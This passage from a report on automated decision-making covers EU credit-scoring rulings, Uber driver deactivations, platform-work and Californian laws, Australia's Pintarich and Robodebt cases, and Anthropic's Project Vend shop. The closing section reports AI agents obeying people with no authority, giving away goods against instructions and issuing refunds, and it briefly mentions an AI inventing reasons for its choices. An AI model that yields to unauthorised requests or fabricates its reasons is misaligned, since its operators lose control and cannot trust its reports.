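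Under the definition of power used here, whether the score has power or only influence depends on the bank's internal rules. If the bank requires its loan officers to refuse anyone below a cut-off, the score binds them. The bank held the power to lend and chose to let the score decide individual cases, so it is in the delegator's position and should answer for the refusals. If officers may lend below the cut-off but hardly ever do, the score only influences them, though the agency may have a good deal of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. The CJEU's test can cover both situations.

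That breadth helps OQ, because an applicant cannot see whether the loan officer had to follow the score or chose to. But she might persuade SCHUFA to correct the score and still not get a loan, since only a lender can grant one. The judgment therefore makes a good case for giving some advisers a decision-maker's duties, but it is a poor guide to who holds the power to decide. A rule that placed all the duties on the agency would leave the bank with too little responsibility.

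### What the person must be told

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know how it was made. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose anything more. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. A federal court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, even though the agency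 had provided no further information.

When CK challenged this, the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her. This included her data, the mathematical formula and the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's explanation.

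The CJEU held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The complexity of a system does not excuse the controller from explaining it. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. As a hypothetical example, the agency might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years.

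A statement like that would help CK spot a wrong address or a missing payment, but it would not help her judge whether the length of time at an address deserves so much weight, which she might also reasonably want to dispute. The statement could also be false. The word "actually" rules out a plausible explanation that does not match the calculation, and the CJEU held that the agency would have to explain any difference between the score it gave CK and the one behind the refusal. Giving an explanation that matches the actual calculation may be harder for systems built on language models than for a credit formula, as Luna's invented reasons for its choice of tea suggest.

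Trade secrets can limit what the person sees, but the company does not decide how much. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what to disclose. National law cannot fix the outcome in advance, so the CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. CK may still have to trust a judge's assessment of material she never sees.

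### The proposed revision

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The main dispute is over the exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. At present, if a human could make the decision just as effectively, that can count against a company's claim that automation is necessary. Under the proposal, the fact that a human could make the decision would no longer be enough to defeat the claim.

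Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, warns that automation could become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute, which concludes that workers would find automated decisions harder to challenge. The Commission's position has some merit, because a person could in principle make almost any decision that a computer makes, so a very strict test of necessity would leave the contract exception nearly empty. But a loose test would let companies create the necessity themselves by designing a service without staff.

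The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, moved away from the Commission's text. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure from the first compromise. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on the second compromise in April, confirms that the prohibition and its limited exemptions would stay. But the April compromise also contains a recital, a passage in the preamble, under which automation can be necessary for a contract even if the decision could be made another way. Recitals carry less weight than articles, but the CJEU relied on one both when it treated a score as a decision and when it recognised a right to an explanation.

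The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Two summaries of it, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, do not mention Article 22, so they do not show whether the April wording survived. Negotiations on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, by noyb's count in *Ranking*, and Parliament was still debating the package in mid-November. The version of Article 22 that the CJEU interpreted in both credit cases is still the law at the end of 2026.

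## Drivers dismissed by software and the laws that require a human decision

The CJEU did not have to establish whether anyone at the bank had read OQ's file. Eight months earlier, in April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to answer a similar question about Uber, whose staff approved the closure of drivers' accounts after software had flagged the drivers for fraud. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it would not apply if the staff had played a real part. The EU, the UK and California have since passed laws relevant to the same problem, but these laws differ on whether software may dismiss anyone.

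### From fraud signal to closed account

Uber told four drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done. Uber did not treat its drivers as employees, so this was not strictly dismissal, but Uber ended their contracts and they could no longer work through the app.

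Uber's process started with software that applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. When the software flagged a case, a risk team in Kraków took over. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber said that staff investigated the facts using internal protocols and their own experience, and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this was meaningful human intervention.

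The Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. The appeal judges wanted to know what difference the staff had made, and Uber did not explain it. Nothing showed that Uber had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond. As WageIndicator's *April 2023* recounts, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a blocked driver and then decided on the basis of the conversation. It concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". (WageIndicator's summary ends by stating the opposite, apparently because it repeats the lower court's finding.)

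This finding is about evidence, and the staff in Kraków may have studied every file with care. But Uber, not the drivers, held the records of the staff's work, so it is reasonable that Uber lost when it produced so little evidence.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which the court considered enough to make human involvement plausible. An interview gives a driver the chance to correct a mistake, but a company could also interview every driver from a script and then do what the software had recommended.

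### What the drivers could find out

The court decided two other cases on the same day, one against Uber and one against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021) describes how drivers had already won an order at first instance for more openness about the data behind Ola's suspensions and wage penalties. Ola also gave each driver a "fraud probability score" and an "earnings profile". Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that such scores and profiles fed into automated decisions about work and pay. (Despite that title, the judgments were about data and not about whether the drivers were employees.)

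As a remedy, the court ordered Uber to give the three drivers access to the personal data behind the deactivations, in a form that let them check whether it was accurate and whether Uber had used it lawfully. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, notes that the companies also had to disclose the factors in their automated decisions and the weight of each "at an aggregated level". Uber had argued that fraudsters and competitors would exploit such details. The court answered that the companies could disclose part of the information and still protect their trade secrets, so a complete refusal was neither necessary nor proportionate.

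Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 the District Court ordered it to pay €584,000 for withholding information from two of the drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day it did so, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the union that supported the case.

Metikoš calls the judgments a partial victory because the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions made solely by software. A driver therefore loses the right if a human makes the final decision, even when that decision relied mostly on an algorithm. So the driver whom Uber interviewed also lost the claim for information. The limit gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer even if the reviewer doesn't improve the decisions. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 required an explanation for a decision that was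 only partly automated.

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €825 million over automated deactivations of drivers across Europe between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, traces the case to a complaint by a human rights organisation on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber had temporarily suspended drivers based on automated findings that, for instance, they had taken detours to inflate fares. The authority also found that computers had permanently closed some accounts over low customer ratings. Uber says it never automated permanent deactivation and plans to appeal.

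### Which decisions software may make

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, forbids platforms to delegate some decisions to software. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or any other decision that harms them as much. Software may still allocate rides and set pay if the platform explains how its systems work and lets people have important decisions reviewed.

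Those everyday decisions can cost a driver as much as a suspension. The foundation WIE International argues, in a collective claim published on the Dutch courts' website, Rechtspraak, that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation already breach Article 22. It says Uber's system directly determines which trips drivers can get and how much they can earn.

A directive binds private companies only once a member state has written it into national law, and most states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to a Digital Platform Observatory analysis reported in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had counted only three, without Lithuania, and found that eight states had not published a draft. Germany was one of the eight,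 so a driver in Berlin still has to rely mainly on Article 22. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have met parts of the Directive, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, sees a serious risk that Czechia will use the Directive as a Trojan horse to reduce protection in other areas of labour law.

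The UK, by contrast, has loosened its restrictions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which let organisations make most significant decisions by software alone if they provide certain safeguards. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The new rules cover decisions with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and a minister can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. Many of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked in London, where a driver in the same position today would probably have to rely on these weaker rules.

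California's Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is narrower than either. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars an employer from relying "solely" on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision, but lets it rely "primarily" on one if a human corroborates the result. In this report's terms, an employer may let the system influence dismissals but may not give it the power to dismiss.

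The bill's predecessor, Senate Bill 7, went further: it would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments as well as dismissal, and independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Employers would usually have had to warn people before using a system. Both houses passed the bill in September 2025, but Newsom vetoed it, and the veto stood in March 2026, according to California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025). He objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

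The new bill still covered deactivation in June 2026, but legislators then removed gig workers from it. A driver whom a platform lawfully treats as a contractor can therefore no longer use the law, although the word "deactivation" remains in one enforcement clause. Employees can also lose its protection if their union explicitly waives it in a collective agreement that offers other protection from algorithmic management. Some federal aviation and defence work is also exempt.

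| | EU Platform Work Directive | UK Data (Use and Access) Act | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can use it** | People working through digital labour platforms, employed or self-employed | Anyone about whom an organisation makes a significant decision using personal data | Employees of private and public employers |
| **May software dismiss on its own?** | No | Yes, with safeguards | No |
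| **What a human must do** | Take the decision | Intervene if the person asks | Corroborate the output if the employer primarily relies on it |
| **What the person receives** | Written reasons, and a reply within two weeks to a request for review | Information about the decision and a chance to respond and contest it | Written notice, a human contact and, on request, a description of their own data |

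None of the three laws requires a recorded grant of authority to the system. The Directive's ban on automated dismissal covers only platforms, so it would not apply to an ordinary shop such as Luna's. Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains that to count as a platform, a business must, among other things, organise paid work at a customer's request and use automated monitoring or decision-making. That definition could still include businesses that do not think of themselves as platforms, such as some agencies for freelancers.

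### Complying on paper

A platform could meet the Directive's requirement for a human decision by paying someone to click "confirm" on two hundred account closures a day. Article 10 guards against this by requiring enough staff with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and by protecting them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. These conditions address the main causes of nominal review, but outsiders may find them hard to check. For example, a platform could set its reviewers a demanding hourly target and still claim that it employs enough of them.

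In the UK, an employer could let software dismiss people and offer human intervention afterwards. If the person who intervenes sees only the score that led to the dismissal, the employee will gain little from asking. Or the employer could add just enough human involvement for the decision to count as partly human, so that the safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply. Metikoš's criticism of the Amsterdam judgments exposes this incentive. Its strength depends on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. Metikoš cites guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Uber's risk team may well have met that standard on paper.

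The weak point in California's law is that it lets a reviewer "corroborate" a decision with the same data that produced the software's output. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that examines timecards and reports an employee as chronically absent. If a reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that the person is on protected leave, the employer may not use the output. But a reviewer could instead check the absences against the same timecards, find that they match, and never open the file. The July 2026 version of the bill would have made this harder by requiring an "independent investigation", according to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, an employers' group that opposed the bill.

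Andon Labs, which claimed to know of conversations missing from Luna's records, could probably have met even the stricter version.

An employer might also deny that it relied "primarily" on the system. The law does not define the term, as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out. But once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the law sensibly requires the employer to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it lacked this kind of proof. Showing that the employer used such a system is difficult, though, because an employer that denies relying primarily on the software has no duty to send the notice, and the employee may never learn that software was involved.

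Even an employee who gets the notice can demand only a description of their own data. That would help them find a wrong clock-in time, but it would not show that the system treats three late arrivals as seriously as one missed shift. The companies in Amsterdam had to disclose such weights as well.

The penalties also differ greatly. California's civil penalty is $500 per violation. Uber says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If they had been Californian employees and each case had counted as one violation, the penalties would have totalled $63,000. The Dutch fine was about fifteen thousand times as large, though it covers more conduct over more years and its size reflects Uber's turnover. California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees in court, which large employers may fear more than the $500 penalty.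 The California law does not expressly give a dismissed employee the right to sue.

### Cost, delay and consistency

Careful human review of Uber's permanent deactivations over low ratings would have cost little. By Uber's own count there were 126 cases, which one person could review in about six months, even spending a full working day on each. Uber cited the number to argue that the fine was disproportionate. Cost is employers' most obvious objection to human decisions, and it is a stronger objection for temporary suspensions, which are probably far more common.

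Delay also matters most for those suspensions. If software detects that a driver is inflating fares, passengers keep paying too much until someone blocks the account. Uber says its suspensions were usually brief, but the Directive has no general exception for brief suspensions. A platform would therefore need staff to make these decisions at night and at weekends, which is easier for Uber than for a small delivery company. Letting software block an account for a few hours until a human decides would answer most of this objection.

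Workers reply that being blocked for even a few hours can be expensive. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said that drivers lost all their income from one moment to the next. Human Rights Watch cites a survey of more than 1,000 food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who worked an average of 63 hours a week for less than €4 an hour after expenses. People on such low pay have little to live on while they wait for a review. If lawmakers allowed automatic blocks, they could require platforms to compensate anyone blocked by mistake. That would put the cost of errors on the company that chose the software and give it a reason to review blocks quickly.

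Employers can also argue that software applies the same rule to everyone, whereas one human reviewer may accept a driver's explanation for a detour that another would treat as fraud. But if the rule does not allow for road closures, the software will flag every driver who takes the diversion. Decisions based on low ratings can still be unfair too, because averaging customers' judgements does not remove their prejudices.

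Inconsistent reviewers also do less harm when they can only spare people the software has flagged. If two reviewers must agree before the company closes an account, as at Uber, the main effect of an erratic reviewer will be to let some guilty drivers stay. Flagged drivers are still treated unfairly when one gets a sympathetic reviewer and another does not. Written reasons can help, because a union can collect them and compare how the company treated similar cases.

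## Australian government decisions made by computer

The Uber cases were about how much humans had contributed to a decision, and Uber lost because it could not show that its staff had really considered the drivers' cases. In 2018 the Federal Court of Australia faced the more basic question of whether anyone had made a decision at all when a computer produced a letter that seemed to announce one. The Australian tax office won by showing that its officer had not yet decided the taxpayer's request.

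### Three rules on official power

An official needs a legal power, usually from a statute, to demand money or refuse a visa, and must stay within the terms of that power. A court can set aside a decision made without such a power, even if the decision was sensible and the official acted in good faith.

Someone who holds a delegated power may not pass it on without permission. When Parliament gives a power to a particular office-holder, it chooses who should use it, and that choice would mean little if the office-holder could hand the power to anyone. Many statutes permit this, however, because the head of a large agency cannot decide every case.

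Officials may also act in a minister's name without formal delegation, under the Carltona principle, which comes from a 1943 English case. Carltona, a food company, objected that a civil servant, rather than the minister, had decided to requisition its factory. The Court of Appeal accepted that ministers have far too much work to decide such matters personally. It treated the official's decision as the minister's own, and noted that the minister had to answer to Parliament for it. Australian courts have allowed similar arrangements for some other office-holders.

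Judges and legislators made these rules for people. Statutes usually allow delegation to a person or to the holder of an office, and a program is neither. The Carltona principle assumes that the minister can question the official and, if necessary, replace them with someone more senior. Australia's federal government avoids the problem by asking Parliament to authorise automated decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for departments that want new legislation, states that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision itself.

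### The tax office's letter

Joseph Pintarich had failed to file his tax returns on time for several years. By November 2014 he owed about A$821,000 in tax and about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia identified who could grant this request. A statute gave the power to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to the office of Deputy Commissioner. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, had authority to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. He could have waived the whole sum, but he believed an internal policy limited him to $75,000.

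Celantano and Pintarich spoke by phone in early December. According to Celantano's notes, he asked Pintarich to pay the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that everything would be "over and done with" if he paid by February, and he asked for this in writing to show his bank. Celantano then entered some details into a computer template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it.

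In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and called this a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The figure was only about $17,000 more than the tax alone. The bank relied on the letter when it lent Pintarich money, and he paid on time. In May 2015 the tax office refused to waive most of the interest and demanded another $344,604.90. A year later it agreed to a partial waiver. Pintarich argued that the tax office had already used its power to waive the interest when it sent the letter, and could not reverse that decision.

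All three appeal judges thought that, on its natural reading, the letter offered to settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich. In their view, a decision to waive interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses the conclusion. Celantano had concluded only that Pintarich could have more time to pay, and nobody else had considered the interest, so nobody had decided to waive it.

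The result can be defended. The statute allowed a waiver only if the Commissioner was satisfied that certain circumstances existed, and no one had considered whether they did. It would also be odd if a bad choice of template could cost the public more than $300,000. The two judges accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, but thought that letters were unlikely to differ often from what their senders intended.

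Duncan Kerr, the dissenting judge, doubted that such cases would stay rare as agencies automated more of their work. He thought the court should ask whether the officer had followed the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. In his view, the tax office could not have disowned a letter that Celantano had dictated and then signed without checking for typing errors, and he saw no reason to treat a computer template differently. He also warned that the expectation that every decision involves a human mental process might soon become "an artefact of the past".

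Kerr's test seems the better one for computers. On the majority's test, whether there is a decision depends on what went on in an officer's mind, and the agency holds nearly all the evidence of that. If a program handles a case from start to finish, there may be no mental process to find. The person affected could then receive an official letter, act on it, and learn afterwards that there had been no decision to enforce or challenge. The majority accepted, though, that their general statement might not apply to every issue.

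Pintarich's case was weaker than Kerr suggested. Kerr thought nothing should have alerted Pintarich to the mistake, but the tax office had sent him three statements between the letter and his payment, showing a growing debt. The letter also did not mention his request for a waiver. A court could have weighed these facts under estoppel, a doctrine that can hold someone to a statement on which another person has relied. The judges raised estoppel and contract at the hearing but decided it was too late for Pintarich to add them, so his loss does not prove that Australian agencies can always disown their letters.

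In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because the appeal had too little prospect of success, according to The Tax Institute (2018). Its commentator thought the legal debate about decisions was practically no help in running a modern tax system. Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required* reports that the tax office later explained that the template had not let the officer change the text or the interest figure. Celantano could still have read the letter and held it back. But the wording was the tax office's own, which makes it harder to treat the mistake as one officer's slip.

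The letter did not bind the state in law, although Pintarich and a bank had relied on it. It did not bind in practice either, because tax office staff never treated the interest as settled. Yet the tax office accepted that the same letter recorded a valid decision to give Pintarich until 30 January to pay. The CJEU took nearly the opposite approach to OQ's credit score. It counted the score as a decision because of its effect on her, and did not require anyone at SCHUFA to have reached a conclusion about her loan.

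### Making the minister responsible for the computer's output

A legislature can avoid the problem in *Pintarich* by deeming, which means that the law treats something as true whether or not it is. Section 495A of the Migration Act, which dates from 2001 according to LSJ's *Computer says no*, lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make any decision that the minister could make under the relevant migration law. The law then treats the program's decision as the minister's own, so nobody needs to prove a mental process. Dozens of other federal statutes let computers decide on an official's behalf. These laws do not appoint a program to public office, since the minister or other official remains the office-holder.

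A similar provision would have helped Pintarich only if it covered the program that produced his letter. The tax office could have replied that it used the template to print letters, not to decide on waivers. Deeming works best when the agency has stated in advance which decisions a program makes, as it would in a grant of authority.

An immigration department spokesperson said that computers help decide to grant some visas, including student visas, but that a human officer makes every refusal decision (The Koala News, *Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system*). This division is sensible, because applicants are unlikely to complain about receiving a visa, but it appears to be the department's choice. The Department of Immigration and Citizenship's *Question taken on notice* (2012) describes section 495A as covering "any purposes" for which the minister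 may decide, which would include refusals.

Deeming provides only part of answerability, by settling who bears the legal consequences of a decision. An applicant knows whose decision to challenge, and the minister cannot say that the computer acted alone. Both are useful after *Pintarich*. But the minister has formed no view of the applicant's case and probably does not know that it exists. The same is true of most decisions that officials make under the Carltona principle, but in those cases an official has considered the file and can explain the decision. When a program decides, someone has to work out the reasons from its rules and data, and deeming does not give anyone that job.

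The duty might come from the condition in section 495A that the program must operate "under the Minister's control". If control meant that someone had to test the program, watch its results and be able to stop it, that person would know enough to explain a decision and be able to correct it. The phrase does not specify any of this. Section 101B of the National Health Act, reproduced in AustLII's *National Health Act 1953*, also allows the minister to arrange for a program to take administrative action "under the Secretary's control", meaning the control of the department's most senior civil servant. An affected person might therefore receive a decision in the minister's name from a program that a civil servant runs.

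Deeming also does not supply judgement. A long-standing rule forbids officials to "fetter" a discretion by applying a fixed policy while being unwilling to consider the individual case. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision-making* (2025) warns departments that Senate committees will look for this problem in any bill that authorises automated decisions. Its examples of discretionary judgements include whether someone is a fit and proper person and whether they have made reasonable efforts. A program could count a person's job applications, but the count would not show whether that effort was reasonable for someone caring for a sick parent. A committee raised the same concern with the home affairs minister Clare O'Neil and sought assurances that no tool would fully automate discretionary decisions, according to iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration,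 biosecurity*.

Section 495B of the Migration Act lets the minister replace a program's decision with a more favourable one if the program was not functioning correctly. This remedy does not cover a program that works as its designers intended but whose design is unlawful.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia ran a scheme, commonly known as Robodebt, that was supposed to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's payment depended on what they had earned in it. The tax office held income figures for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt's software spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

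Suppose, with invented and simplified figures, that a student is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of a year and receives a benefit of $500 in each. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150 a fortnight. She has followed the rules and owes nothing. But her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income her benefit should have been only

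$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $75

a fortnight. The software would conclude that the government had overpaid her by $425 in each of the 13 fortnights, and would calculate a debt of $5,525.

Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings but not for those with irregular work, who are common among welfare recipients. Staff used to investigate discrepancies themselves, for instance by contacting employers, but under Robodebt recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

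When the Federal Court approved a first Robodebt settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million of this. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food or died by suicide because of the scheme.

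The demands had no lawful basis, but they bound people in practice because the government deducted money from benefits, took tax refunds and used private debt collectors. They stopped binding people only after the government conceded, in Deanna Amato's 2019 case, that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

A deeming provision would not have made Robodebt lawful. Social security law already let the head of the department use computer programs to make decisions, but that did not authorise every method a program could carry out. Officials had no power to demand money without adequate proof of a debt, whether they calculated the debt by hand or by computer, so they had no such power to pass on.

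The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, which assessed income by the fortnight, but the proposal that went to the cabinet stated that no change to the law was necessary. The failure therefore began with people who either did not check whether they had the power or ignored the answer.

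The right of appeal did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. A government appeal against his rulings would have brought the question before a higher body in public, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method on other people. An appeal can correct one decision without changing the rule that produced it. This matters more with software than with a careless official, because the same rule may be producing thousands of other decisions.

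Robodebt was not AI in any strict sense. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5* notes that automated decisions existed long before AI and range from fixed formulas to machine learning. The Robodebt software had hardly any discretion, so it was closer to a tool for applying a rule than to a delegate. The officials who chose averaging had in effect made the decision for everyone. If a system had more discretion, it would be harder to trace an unlawful result to one choice that a lawyer could have checked in advance.

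In June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach approved a second robodebt settlement of $548.5 million, on top of $112 million from the first. About 125,000 people will share $475 million of it, or $3,800 each on average. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Recipients should get their money before the end of 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, and the government planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits. The litigation funder behind the class action has since gone to an appeals court over the payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). The money comes from public funds, so taxpayers bear the cost rather than the officials who approved the scheme.

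### The framework Australia has not yet adopted

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. The government agreed to do so in 2023, according to Brookes in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing the framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. By 5 November it had not announced a date for a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026).

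Meanwhile, agencies have kept automating decisions. Since November 2025, a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much support older people receive at home. Human assessors visit applicants and enter the data, but they cannot override the result. Some people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and received a lower classification. The department had 834 requests for internal review in the tool's first months. That number alone does not measure how often the tool is wrong, because it leaves out the total number of assessments and the people who never complained.

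The tool binds assessors in the sense used here, even those who have met the applicant and are convinced that the classification is too low. Unlike Robodebt's averaged debts, the tool is provided for in rules made under the Aged Care Act, so legal authority alone does not prevent this kind of harm. The Senate has passed a bill that would require such tools to support assessors' professional judgement, not replace it, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported in July.

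Another bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations" under the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. These include exercising a discretion and forming a "state of mind". The phrase "state of mind" seems to respond to *Pintarich*, because the law would treat the computer as having the mental process that the majority could not find in Celantano. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objects that people's most basic rights are at stake and that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review. His second point is more serious, because the need for someone who can reconsider the result grows as Parliament gives a program more judgement to exercise.

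Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to rival the government's unfinished framework. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents the bill as Australia's first mandatory framework for automated government decisions. Agencies would have to tell people when a system made a decision, explain the basis for it and let them ask for a review. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) adds that agencies would have to assess risks and keep humans accountable, and generally could not automate discretionary judgements.

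The bill would not authorise any automation, so an agency would still need a power from another statute. The rule that Robodebt broke would stay in place, and the bill would add duties to explain and review. But the ban on automating discretion has exceptions, and a later Parliament could create more, as the disability bill would for one scheme. The House of Representatives was still considering Chaney's bill in November. That month the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, called for compulsory audits, a public list of automated systems and an independent body with the power to investigate them. Auditors examining Robodebt in 2015 could have asked which statute allowed averaging before anyone received a demand.

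## An AI chief executive and false claims of authority in the Project Vend shops

An official who receives an order can ask who gave it and what authority they had. In Project Vend, the office shops that Anthropic and Andon Labs ran in 2025, an AI chief executive gave orders to an AI shopkeeper. Both AIs also followed orders from people who had no authority to give them.

### The shopkeeper and its superior

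Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a June 2025 report on the first phase, describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office that consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. An AI agent (a language model that can act through software tools) ran the shop under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Its instructions were to make a profit.

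The shop lost money. Nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, and they talked Claudius into discounts and free goods. One customer questioned offering a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic published a second report, also titled *Project Vend*, in December 2025. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools, and put another AI agent, called Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius as chief executive. Seymour's job was to press Claudius to perform and to stop it from giving so much away.

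Seymour set targets for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in their Slack channel. In one message, Seymour required the chief executive's approval for every financial decision and prohibited prices that left a margin below 50 per cent. Anthropic had made Seymour the manager, so these decisions bound Claudius.

Anthropic set one limit that neither agent could change. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so it had to go to a human before buying anything. Even if an employee persuaded Claudius to buy a gold bar, it could not pay for one on its own.

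### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of items given away fell by half. Seymour refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

Meanwhile, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic points out that both meant giving up the revenue entirely. A 25 per cent discount on a $20 item costs the shop $5, while a refund costs it the whole $20. The shop could therefore have lost more through refunds than it saved on discounts, but we can't tell without knowing the sums involved. Seymour's rule applied to all financial decisions, including refunds, so the weakness was in how Seymour used its power to approve them.

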